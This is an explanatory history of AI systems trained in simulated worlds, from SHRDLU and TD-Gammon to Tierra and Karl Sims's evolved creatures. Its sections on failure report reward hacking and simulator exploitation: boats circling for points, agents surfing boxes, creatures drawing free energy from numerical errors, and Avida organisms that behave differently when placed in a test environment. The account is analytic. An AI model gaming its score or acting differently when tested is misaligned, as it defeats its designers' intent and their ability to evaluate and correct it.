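# AI trained in simulated worlds: a history of failures, and how learning from a simulator can hurt performance on the real task

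## What a simulator stands in for, and what can go wrong

Many AI systems are trained or first tested in a computer model of the setting where they will work. Robots practise walking on simulated ground, game programs play millions of games against themselves, and conversational assistants talk to programs that play the customer. Researchers have used simulated worlds since about 1970, mostly because learning in the real one is slow, expensive or dangerous. Some of these systems went on to do the real task well, a few of them better than any person, but many others did badly at it. Whether this record amounts to a history of failure depends on the individual cases. This history covers simulated worlds in which people build, train or test a system, and leaves out other uses of simulation in AI research, such as modelling the brain.

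### The basic terms, in a heated house

Suppose a program runs the central heating in a house. Every few minutes it reads the thermometers and decides whether to fire the boiler. Its owner wants warm rooms and a low gas bill. The house, including its draughts and occupants, is the *target*, the setting in which the program finally has to perform. The rule that turns thermometer readings into boiler commands is the program's *policy*, or *controller*. Instead of following a rule written by hand, the program can learn one through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards.

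Jeen (2025) points out in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis that also uses the heating example, that hard problems typically take billions of interactions, which would take hundreds of years to collect in the physical world. A real house provides only one winter of practice a year, and a half-trained policy may burst the pipes. So the engineer writes a *simulator*, a program that stands in for the target. It takes the current temperatures and a boiler command and computes the temperatures a few minutes later. The policy practises in the simulator for as many winters as computing time allows, and then the engineer installs it in the house. Moving a trained system from the simulator to the target is called *transfer*, though roboticists usually say sim-to-real.

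Simulators can produce robot training data much faster than real robots can. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that one large effort needed 50 people at 13 institutions and a full year to record 76,000 runs of a real robot arm, while a simulator produced 780,000 runs for a humanoid robot in 11 hours. A simulator can also repeat a slipping grasp 1,000 times for a robot hand that has to learn to recover from it, and simulated falls don't damage the robot. However, each simulated run may be less useful than a real one, because a program computed what happened in it.

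The *reality gap* is the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the target behaves. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides it mainly into dynamics (what happens next, given a state and an action) and perception (what the sensors report). A simulated house that loses heat too slowly has a dynamics gap. If its thermometers are always exactly right, unlike real ones, it also has a perception gap. In practice the reality gap consists of many small discrepancies, some of them obscure. For instance, a real battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot's motors push less hard than they did in a simulator that ignores the drop.

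The *performance gap* is a different quantity, and it belongs to a particular policy. Write J_sim(π) for the total reward that policy π collects on average in the simulator, and J_target(π) for what it collects on the target. Then

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_target(π)|

If the heating policy cuts the gas bill by 30% in the simulator and by 10% in the house, the performance gap is 20 percentage points. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that exact copying is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy can tolerate differences that are irrelevant to its task. They define the goal of transfer as minimizing the performance gap. A policy that leaves the house freezing in both the simulator and the real house has a gap of zero, so this definition is too simple if taken literally.

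### Games, where the simulator is the target

The size of the reality gap depends first on where the simulator comes from. A simulated board game need not have any gap, because a computer that applies the rules correctly is playing the real game. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, wrote that such games are attractive for research partly because the board, the legal moves and the end of the game are all easy to simulate. For backgammon, random numbers replace the dice.

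Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing both sides. A neural network took each position as input and estimated the expected outcome, and the program chose the legal move that led to the best estimate for the side to play. After every move, a learning rule adjusted the earlier estimates towards the newer one, and at the end of the game it adjusted them towards the true result. At first both sides played randomly, and a game could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Stronger versions added hand-designed features of the position. In 1991 one of them played 51 games against three of the world's best players and finished only 13 points behind. A later one lost a 40-game session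 to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

The simulator matched real backgammon exactly, except that the training games left out the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes. Only the cube could therefore cause problems in transfer, and Tesauro added a formula for it afterwards. Among the program's remaining weaknesses, Robertie listed minor errors with the cube and some in the endgame.

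Go followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In the second game, which it won, it made a now famous move, Move 37, that broke a convention Go players learn as children. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, quotes David Silver of DeepMind recalling that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. A move has the same consequences on a simulated board as on a wooden one, so the skill AlphaGo gained in simulated play carried over fully to real games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0.

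In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied one method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), again giving the program only the rules. The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, roughly 1,400 a second, on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none.

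Researchers can check that a simulator matches its game by replaying real games in it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) built a simulator of an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. They replayed 10,000 real games in it, and the simulated board matched the real one on every square at every turn. The simulator could run 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics chip, while the online game takes half a second per turn. After a week of training on four chips, their program came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month run on the public server. The replay test applies to the version of the game that was live in September 2026, and a later change to the rules would make the simulator differ from the game.

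The rules of a game do not determine how an opponent will play. A program that has only played itself may therefore struggle against people who play differently, even if it trained on a perfect copy of the board. The programs in these cases still played very well against people.

### Physics engines and learned simulators

Few tasks outside games come with a rulebook. For a robot, the usual simulator is a physics engine, a program that uses the equations of mechanics to compute how bodies move and collide. To run fast, engines treat most objects as perfectly rigid, advance time in small jumps and simplify what happens where two surfaces touch. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, lets touching bodies sink into each other very slightly to make the calculation smoother. For many tasks this does no harm, according to *Physical AI*, but in tight-fitting assembly a simulated part may slide into place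 where the real one would jam. Even when the equations are well known, someone has to find the values to put in them, and friction, for example, is hard to measure and changes as parts wear. Jeen estimates that configuring a faithful simulator takes an engineer months or years.

Researchers disagree about how good such a simulator can get. Jeen counts simulators of fusion reactor plasma as "perfect", in the loose sense that their output is in practice indistinguishable from real data. Aljalbout and colleagues say that no simulator of physical reality is perfect. The disagreement is partly about what "perfect" means, since a simulator can be good enough for one task and useless for another. The word is literally true only of simulators of games with known rules.

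The other route is to learn the simulator from data. The engineer could fit the house with sensors, log a winter, and train a neural network to predict the next temperatures from the current ones and the boiler command. This kind of simulator is called a *world model*. It can cover things that are hard to write equations for, such as how cloth folds. Jeen says it will always be somewhat wrong, because a finite log cannot contain every situation and a finite network can only approximate the situations the log does contain. The gaps in the log are probably the worse problem. If the boiler never went off overnight during the logged winter, the log has no data on how cold the house would get by morning, but the network will still predict a temperature.

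Errors in a world model are also harder to trace. An engineer can usually trace a physics engine's mistake to a wrong number or a missing mechanism, but a network's mistake is spread across its weights. The errors can be biased, too. Robot recordings made for teaching mostly show successes, so, as *Physical AI* warns, a model that learns from them tends to predict that whatever the robot tries will work.

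### Three kinds of failure

A simulator can pose difficulties that the target does not have. These *artifactual problems* mainly waste research effort. Suppose the heating simulator recomputes temperatures only once an hour. Its rooms then jump by several degrees at a time, and the engineer may spend a month finding ways to handle jumps that don't occur in real rooms. In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues list unstable grasps among the by-products of simplified contact models, so a method that steadies a simulated hand may be solving a problem no real hand has. This kind of failure is hard to detect from scores, because the work is going well on the simulator.

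*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. It can occur even when the simulator's physics are accurate. If every simulated winter is mild, for example, the policy has had no practice at minus fifteen. Errors can also compound, because a poor action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* gives a formula for this in policies that imitate an expert, taken from work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Let ε be the chance of an error per step in situations the expert would meet, and let the penalty at each step be at most 1. The extra penalty over T steps can then grow like T²ε, compared with Tε if the errors were independent. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is on the order of 10 instead of 0.1. A common precaution is domain randomization, which varies the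 simulator's settings at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them.

*Simulator exploitation* means scoring well by relying on something that is true only in the simulator. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, whether that is real skill or a bug. Suppose a rounding error adds a little heat to the simulated house each time the boiler switches on, without using any gas. The policy will learn to switch the boiler on and off all day, which lowers the simulated gas bill but wears out the real boiler. Dharna and colleagues recount a similar case from a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues ran in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let a player push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. More training in the same simulator may well make this kind of failure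 worse, because the problem isn't a lack of practice, unlike in the example of the mild winters.

Exploitation is easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on a stated goal that does not capture what the designer wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to collect points found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there without finishing the race, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and averaged 20% more points than human players. The program was playing the actual game, so the problem was not a simulator error. One test is whether the behavior would continue in a flawless simulator. The box surfing would stop, but the boat would keep circling. Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both and call the boundary fuzzy, but they note that the repairs usually differ. Stopping the boat's circling requires changing what earns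 points, while stopping the box surfing requires fixing the simulator's physics.

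## SHRDLU and the blocks world, 1970 to 1985

Around 1970, researchers at MIT's AI laboratory were trying to make programs act intelligently on a table of toy blocks, which in some projects existed only inside the computer. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the laboratory, justified this choice in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) by arguing that a young science does best to understand a few particular problems thoroughly. They knew how much this left out. Any six-year-old, they wrote, understands far more about time, or about owning or breaking things, than their programs did, and the common sense needed to change a tyre could fill a small book.

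They planned to start with *microworlds*, small models that each covered one part of life with a few objects and rules. They called a microworld a "fairyland" because almost any statement about it would be false if made about the real world. One contained blocks, wedges and pyramids, and another was to cover the stories in children's schoolbooks. They hoped to build several and then "knit them together" into a system that could learn more by reading.

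Minsky and Papert justified the fairyland by comparing it to how an engineer analyses a machine. The engineer first assumes perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations then give an absurd result, infinite resistance at one frequency. The engineer takes this as a sign that the real machine resonates near that frequency, adds damping to the model and solves it again there.

The best-known product of the programme was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral project. A user typed English sentences, and the program replied and moved a simulated robot arm among simulated blocks. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd said that Minsky had suggested children's stories as the subject, reasoning that they are simpler than stories for adults, but Winograd doubted this. Others in the laboratory were already building robots that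 moved real blocks, so he settled on a conversation about moving blocks. Nobody ever connected a real arm to his program. Winograd was interested in language, and he wrote in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) that a very small subject made it possible to study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together.

### One command and one question

The first command in Winograd's published conversation with SHRDLU was "pick up a big red block". Its parser, which works out grammatical structure, split this into a verb and the noun group "a big red block". SHRDLU then turned the noun group into a short search program that chose a block, checked that it was red and then that it was big, and went back to choose another if either check failed. Winograd's central idea was that the meaning of a phrase is a procedure of this kind. The program searched a database of facts, such as that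 object B1 is a block, is red and supports B2.

The verb set up the goal of grasping the block that the search had found. Winograd had written a procedure for each kind of goal, and most of these procedures set up further goals. A green block was standing on the red one, so the program first had to clear the red block's top by finding an empty place for the green block and moving the hand there. Once the chain reached simple movements, the program carried them out, picked up the red block and printed "OK". It kept a record of its goals, so if a user later asked why it had done something, it could print the next goal up the chain. A user who kept asking why eventually got the answer "because you asked me to".

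SHRDLU carried out a movement by changing the recorded positions and redrawing the picture on a television screen. The arm could not miss a block or let it slip. Some tasks were still impossible under the rules. When Winograd typed a command to stack up two pyramids, the program tried and then printed that it couldn't.

The database also helped the program parse ambiguous commands. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is already in the box. The parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single object. Because "the" implies one particular object, the program searched the database for it, found no such pyramid, and switched to the other reading. It did this before it had finished parsing the sentence.

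A question went through the same stages but ended in a deduction instead of a movement. In one exchange, Winograd typed that the blue pyramid was his, that he owned the blocks that weren't red, and that he owned nothing that supported a pyramid. The program stored the first statement as a fact and the other two as rules. Then he asked whether he owned the box. The blue pyramid was in the box, and the program counted a box as supporting whatever was inside it, so the rule about supporting pyramids applied and the program printed "NO". Replies took 10 or 15 seconds on average.

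### What the blocks world left out

SHRDLU had a complete and correct database of every object's shape, colour, size and position, so it did not need to see anything. When Winograd typed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program printed that there had been only four, and listed them. He had designed it to check claims about position because it had full information about them. It had no independent information about ownership, so it accepted whatever the user typed on that subject.

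Researchers building real robots were finding out how much work a simulated world saved. Britain's Science Research Council had asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) reported disenchantment at every centre building robots with real eyes and hands. Their machines needed a discouraging amount of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn was proving formidably hard. Some theorists concluded that they could study robot reasoning without a robot, by giving a program statements about where the blocks were.

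Nothing in the blocks world moved on its own. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) points out that no wind-up toy car could race across the table, and that there were no other agents whose aims the program had to work out. SHRDLU could add a new word, but only if its dictionary already covered every word in the definition. Winograd typed in a definition of "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then built one. The same paper's statement that SHRDLU did not learn new words is therefore a little too strong.

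Less obviously, few things could matter in the blocks world. Winograd gave the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. Listeners get this right because they know that tools don't mend bottles and that nobody polishes a broken table. In the blocks world, "it" usually meant one of about ten objects, and rules about which objects had come up recently were normally enough to pick the right one.

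The blocks world lacked difficulties that the real task has, a complaint that the roboticist Rodney Brooks later made about simulated robots. This is the opposite of an artifactual problem, which exists only in the simulation. SHRDLU also differs from the hide-and-seek players that learned to surf on boxes. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's grammar and procedures by hand, so there was no training or reward, and the program did not exploit a bug. Its rules were correct for the blocks world, but the problem was a poor choice, because a program could solve it completely without making any progress on what is hard elsewhere.

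### Why it did not grow

Researchers tried to extend SHRDLU. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) quotes a 1973 grant proposal in which Minsky and Papert wrote that several people had been adding features to it but had not got very far, because the details of the original program were so complex. In another proposal two years later, MIT researchers conceded that extending this kind of ability to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward".

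The laboratory's vision research did partly generalize. Adolfo Guzman had written a program that divided a line drawing of a heap of blocks into separate objects by examining how lines met at the corners. David Waltz extended the method to shadows and cracks. But the method relied on straight edges, as Dreyfus points out, so it didn't work for curved objects.

Programs meant to understand children's stories did worse. According to Dreyfus, they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody knew how to supply it. Minsky had once predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

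By the mid-1970s the MIT group had turned to *frames*, which are bundles of knowledge attached to individual words or situations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert use the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather." The frame for "tickle" records that feathers are typical tools for tickling, so the program takes the feather to be John's tool. If the sentence ends "with the funny nose" instead, the frame rules out the nose as a tool, so the program takes the phrase to describe the girl. This method supplies common sense one word at a time, so it can work only if the total amount needed is manageable.

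The laboratory and its critics disagreed on that point. Minsky and Papert had considered a story in which a girl called Janet offers her lollipop for another child's ball. They listed what a reader has to know to follow it, including what bargaining, stealing and pretending are and how the value of a food compares with that of a toy. They wrote that the list seemed endless at first but was "only large".

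Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis and called it a triumph of human intelligence. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were just enough for a slow conversation about a table top. In his view, a wider subject would run into the *combinatorial explosion*, the very fast growth in the number of ways to combine facts as facts are added. Ten facts can be combined three at a time in 120 ways, for example, and a thousand facts in about 166 million.

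Dreyfus thought the problem was the idea of a separate microworld, which better search methods would not fix. His example was the conversation about owning, which Simon, one of the founders of AI, had analysed. SHRDLU could print whether the user owned the box, but it could not report how anyone had acquired it, check for a receipt, or treat a request to move someone else's box differently. Simon described its test for ownership as whether an object carried the tag "owned". This slightly understates what the program did, since it derived its answer from two rules, but those rules contained nothing about what ownership involves. Dreyfus argued more broadly that real sub-worlds, such as business or the theatre, make sense only to people who already share the everyday world. On his view, a set of facts about blocks is not a small piece of that world, so joining many such sets would not produce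 it.

The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point in 1985 with an imaginary conversation, reproduced in *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026). A user offers SHRDLU a squirtgun for a big red block. The program doesn't have the word "trade", so the user defines it as a free exchange of property. It doesn't have "free" either, and defining "free" requires "act", which in turn requires "people". Defining "steeple" had been easy because a steeple consisted entirely of blocks. Haugeland concluded that the world of trading cannot be "micro", because there is no natural boundary around what might be relevant to a trade.

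The failed extensions count against the plan of combining microworlds, which had been the main reason to think results about blocks would matter elsewhere. They don't show which critic was right, since Lighthill and the two philosophers all expected the extensions to fail.

### The case for idealized models

*Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) quotes Haugeland's answer to the defence that all sciences simplify. A frictionless wheel is a good approximation because real wheels differ from it only slightly and in ways that theory can locate, whereas the blocks world resembles a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". The same answer applies to Minsky and Papert's engineer, who knows that the first model omits friction, roughly what friction does and how to put it back, whereas nobody knew what to add to the blocks world to bring it closer to a playroom.

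The defence works better for Winograd's narrower aim of studying how the parts of language processing fit together. Lighthill credited the thesis with starting a movement in psycholinguistics towards the view that people use knowledge of the subject even in the fine details of processing a sentence. He also praised the programming languages that came out of AI research for features such as automatic back-tracking, which undoes a failed attempt and tries an alternative. SHRDLU used two of these languages. *Grounded Semantic Composition for Visual Scenes* (2011) traced its method of using meaning during parsing back to SHRDLU.

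Simulated blocks also came back into use. *Learning Interpretable Spatial Operations in a Rich 3D Blocks World* (2017) describes a project that showed people online pairs of block scenes and collected instructions from them, with no limit on the words they used. This unrestricted language avoids part of the original problem, though the blocks were still simple. Haugeland also thought the microworld research was worthwhile, and credited the researchers with the important discovery that the world does not divide into independent fragments.

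Winograd came to agree with much of the criticism. In 1973 he had presented the Coke bottle as a shortcoming for later work to address. He later wrote, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, that the programs of the period were "brittle" and handled the fragments and metaphors of natural speech badly. In his 1991 chapter *Thinking machines* he found more truth in the criticisms of AI than in the enthusiastic predictions, and compared the intelligence that AI could achieve, as researchers then conceived it, to that of a bureaucracy. By then, partly because of conversations with Dreyfus, he had left the field to study how people use computers. He told Vendelø in 2000 that he still believed thinking to be a purely mechanical process, but he had given up the assumption that thinking about a dog means activating something like a computer's symbol for "dog".

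In the same interview he said that dictation programs had become fairly accurate through statistics and processing power, without any logical understanding, and that nobody in the MIT laboratory had studied statistics in his time. Large language models, which *What's my model inside of?* (2024) describes as massive neural networks trained on text from across the internet, later handled open-ended language in much the same way. *The Universe of Discourse* recounts an exchange from February 2026 in which its author offered Claude, Anthropic's language model, a squirtgun for a big red block. Claude replied that neither of them could hand anything over, but that it could simply add a red block to the table.

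## Evolved digital creatures: Tierra and Karl Sims, 1990 to 2001

Other researchers had found Winograd's hand-written SHRDLU too intricate to extend. Researchers in artificial life, a field that Chris Langton launched with a workshop at Los Alamos in 1987, hoped to avoid writing the complicated parts themselves. They would put simple programs or bodies into a simulated world and let evolution make them complex. Karl Sims, whose swimming and walking creatures are among the field's best-known products, thought that a control system capable of intelligent behaviour might be too messy for anyone to understand. Evolution could still produce one, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the design.

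The usual tool is an *evolutionary algorithm*. It starts with a population of random candidates, such as 300 controllers for a walking robot, and gives each a score, called its *fitness*, such as the distance the robot walks. The algorithm discards the low scorers (selection) and replaces them with copies of the high scorers, each slightly altered at random (mutation). Some copies combine parts of two parents. After many rounds, the population usually scores much better. Fitness plays the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning, so a candidate can raise its score by exploiting an error in the simulator.

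*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this procedure to breeding horses for speed. A computer can also run something closer to natural selection, with no score. Programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves most successfully become common.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, took the second route. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), his aim was to "synthesize rather than simulate life". He counted a system as living if it copied itself and could keep evolving without a preset limit. His system, Tierra, therefore had no outside target to match and, like a computer version of a board game, no reality gap.

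Tierra's world was a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each creature was a short program that copied itself. Processor time stood for energy, and memory stood for living space. Ray invented a new machine language because almost any random change breaks a program written in an ordinary one. The new language had only 32 instructions, and a program jumped to the nearest matching pattern of instructions instead of to a numbered address. The system flipped about one random bit for every 10,000 instructions the creatures executed, and it flipped bits more often while they were copying themselves. Once the soup was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing creatures, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

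Ray wrote the first creature himself, in 80 instructions. It searched for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, reserved that much memory and called its copying routine. About 375 of these creatures filled the soup.

Parasites came next, typically within the first few million instructions executed, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 can turn the pattern that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the creature's end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. Tierra stopped creatures from overwriting each other but let them run each other's code, so these offspring could use the copying routine of a neighbour a few hundred instructions away.

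Creatures with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite with 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Their descendants included creatures that could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters that invaded the groups. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to spend perhaps years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

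Ray had expected creatures to exploit features of the operating system, and when they ran their neighbours' code, he treated this as the result of the experiment. In a simulator that stood in for something else, the same behaviour might count as exploiting a security hole.

Much of the evolution went towards simpler creatures. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported in 1992 that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Creatures of up to 23,000 instructions also appeared, but some of the larger sizes quickly died out. Short creatures may have had an advantage because of how Tierra shared out processor time. If every creature gets the same amount, short ones finish copying sooner. Standish (2003), in *Open-ended artificial evolution*, removed this advantage by running Tierra in a mode where a creature's share of time grows with its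 length. The creatures got longer, but not more complex by his measure.

Ray had hoped for a parallel to the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal body plans appeared. His later account, *Evolution of Complexity*, says that Tierra's rich adaptive evolution lasted a long time and then ended. He tried to do better with a version of Tierra for a computer network, and described the central problem as understanding how evolution creates complexity without limit.

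### How Sims encoded a creature

Sims, who worked in computer graphics at Thinking Machines Corporation, gave his creatures bodies. *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994) describes one version of his system, in which creatures competed against each other. In the other version, each creature performed alone and received a fitness score for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light.

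A creature's genes were a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node specified the dimensions of one rigid block, the type of joint that attached it to its parent, and how far the joint could turn. Each arrow specified where to attach the next block, at what angle and at what scale. The program built the body by following the arrows from a root node. Two arrows from a trunk to the same leg node produced two legs, so a mutation in that node changed both. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of segments, up to a limit stored in the node.

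Each node also contained a small control network. Its sensors reported joint angles, contact with other surfaces and the direction of a light. Each "neuron" computed one of 23 functions of up to three inputs, such as a sum, a memory or a sine wave. The outputs drove the joints, whose maximum force depended on the thickness of the blocks. When the program copied a leg, it copied the leg's network too. Some neurons belonged to no particular block and could coordinate the whole body.

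Populations usually had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. 40% of the offspring had one parent, and the rest had two. A hundred generations took about three hours on a 32-processor parallel computer.

For swimming, Sims turned gravity off and made the simulated water resist every moving surface. He scored each creature on the speed of its centre of mass over a test of perhaps ten simulated seconds. He based that speed on the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles scored poorly, and gave extra weight to the end of the test, so that steady paddling scored higher than one push followed by a glide. For walking, he restored gravity, added a floor with friction and counted only horizontal speed.

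Lehman and colleagues recount that Sims's first attempts to evolve walking produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. A real tower would also move fast as it fell, so this was reward hacking rather than simulator exploitation. Sims then changed the test to let each creature collapse first, with its muscles and the floor's friction switched off, and started scoring only when its centre of mass had stopped sinking.

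Later runs produced paddlers, water snakes, inchworm-like crawlers and creatures that hopped. The programmers Taylor and Massey rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and 2000. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, they credited the beauty of these movements as much to the accurate physics as to the evolved controllers.

### Free energy from a twitching limb

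Sims's first simulator had less accurate physics because it calculated motion with Euler's method, a simple technique. Some early swimmers exploited this by twitching small body parts very quickly to move at impossible speeds.

A simulator advances time in steps of, say, h seconds. Euler's method takes the velocity v and acceleration a at the start of a step and assumes that both stay the same until its end:

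x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v + h·a

The simplest example is a limb on a spring. Sims's joints did have springs, which pushed a limb back if it turned too far. If x is the limb's distance from its rest position, its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. In a real limb without friction, energy moves back and forth between the spring and the limb's motion. The total energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², where v is the limb's speed, and it stays constant.

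Suppose the limb starts at rest with the spring stretched to x = 1. After one Euler step it is still at x = 1, because its velocity at the start was zero, but it now has a velocity of −hω². The spring stores as much energy as before, and the limb has some energy of motion as well. That extra energy came from nowhere. Substituting the two update rules into the formula for energy shows that the same thing happens at every step, wherever the limb is:

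E_new = E × (1 + h²ω²)

If the simulator advances in steps of a thousandth of a second, a limb that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, which the drag of the water can easily absorb. The energy of a limb that swings ten times a second grows by a factor of about 51 each second. So a slow swimmer behaves almost correctly, while a twitching one gets extra energy from the simulator and can use it to push against the water. A researcher who tested the simulator only on ordinary movements would probably not notice the error.

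Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which adjusted the step size based on an estimate of its own error. He also fixed a collision-handling bug that had let creatures shoot into the air, and so score highly for jumping, by touching two of their own corners together in a certain way. Sims concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily a practical one.

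Taylor and Massey used a commercial physics engine and still had this problem. They simulated time in steps of a twentieth of a second, and some creatures moved so violently that the errors grew until their body parts flew off in random directions. Shorter steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower, so they instead counted the engine's warnings and stopped any creature that caused too many. The other engines they tried also had weaknesses. Ray, who had moved on to breeding such creatures by selecting them by eye, deliberately kept some whose parts flew off and came back, because he liked how they looked.

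### Bugs in other simulators

Lehman and colleagues collected similar stories from the researchers involved. Nick Cheney's group evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out. The robots used the energy from these pushes to vibrate across the floor.

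In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect solutions suspiciously early. These solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot. In the video game *NERO*, robots walked up vertical walls by wiggling in a way that exploited a little-known bug in the game's engine.

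Researchers fixed most of these bugs with a patch or two, but one collaboration ended because of them. William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists ruled that out, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the project.

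A simulator bug can also make a task harder. After a change to the simulator of a robot arm, evolution took five times as long to find a way to reach a target. The arm's main motor had stopped working, and the evolved controllers were turning the whole robot by whipping its elbow back and forth. The problem was an artifact of the simulator, so solving it taught the researchers about their bug but little about reaching.

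An odd case comes from Avida, a system broadly similar to Tierra. Charles Ofria wanted to stop its organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when those inputs appeared. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed the test by luck. The test environment was the simulator here and the main environment was the target, and organisms survived because they reproduced more slowly in the test.

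Dharna and colleagues' sequel to this collection adds two cases from physics simulators, besides the box surfing in hide-and-seek. In the same game, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to force it through the wall, which left the seekers without a ramp to climb. The other case involved a simulated humanoid robot. Researchers usually end a run when the robot's torso drops too low, but Batra and colleagues removed that rule to see what other gaits were possible. The robot fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The usual rule may have prevented a legitimate way of moving, which is at least as likely as an error in the physics.

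Neither collection can show what share of projects is affected by simulator exploitation. Lehman and colleagues advertised on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 as a "greatest hits" selection, and Dharna and colleagues present 26 curated stories. People whose simulators worked as intended had no reason to write in. On the other hand, research papers usually describe only the final, successful experiment, so many exploits are never published. The stories are still good evidence that exploitation occurs in many kinds of simulator, and Lehman and colleagues call it common knowledge among experienced people in their field.

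In most of these cases the researchers noticed the trick, often by watching the creature move, and lost only some time. Few of the creatures were going to be used outside the computer. Such tricks mattered more for evolved controllers that had to work on real robots, and later for a program that learned to play the video game *Doom* inside a learned world model.

### Brooks's diagnosis

By 2001 artificial life and AI both had a reputation for failure. In *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in *Nature*, Brooks (2001) thought this partly unfair, since film studios were already using artificial-life models to animate crowds. But he agreed that neither field had made anything a person could mistake for a living organism for more than an instant. This puzzled him, because computer models predict the behaviour of fluids, planets and nuclear explosions very well.

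Brooks considered four explanations. Researchers might have a few parameters wrong, their models might be too simple, or their computers might be too slow, and in those cases the existing ideas would be enough. Fourth, the models might lack something nobody had yet imagined. He compared this to simulating falling objects without knowing about mass. The falls would look right, and the mistake would show up only when objects collided.

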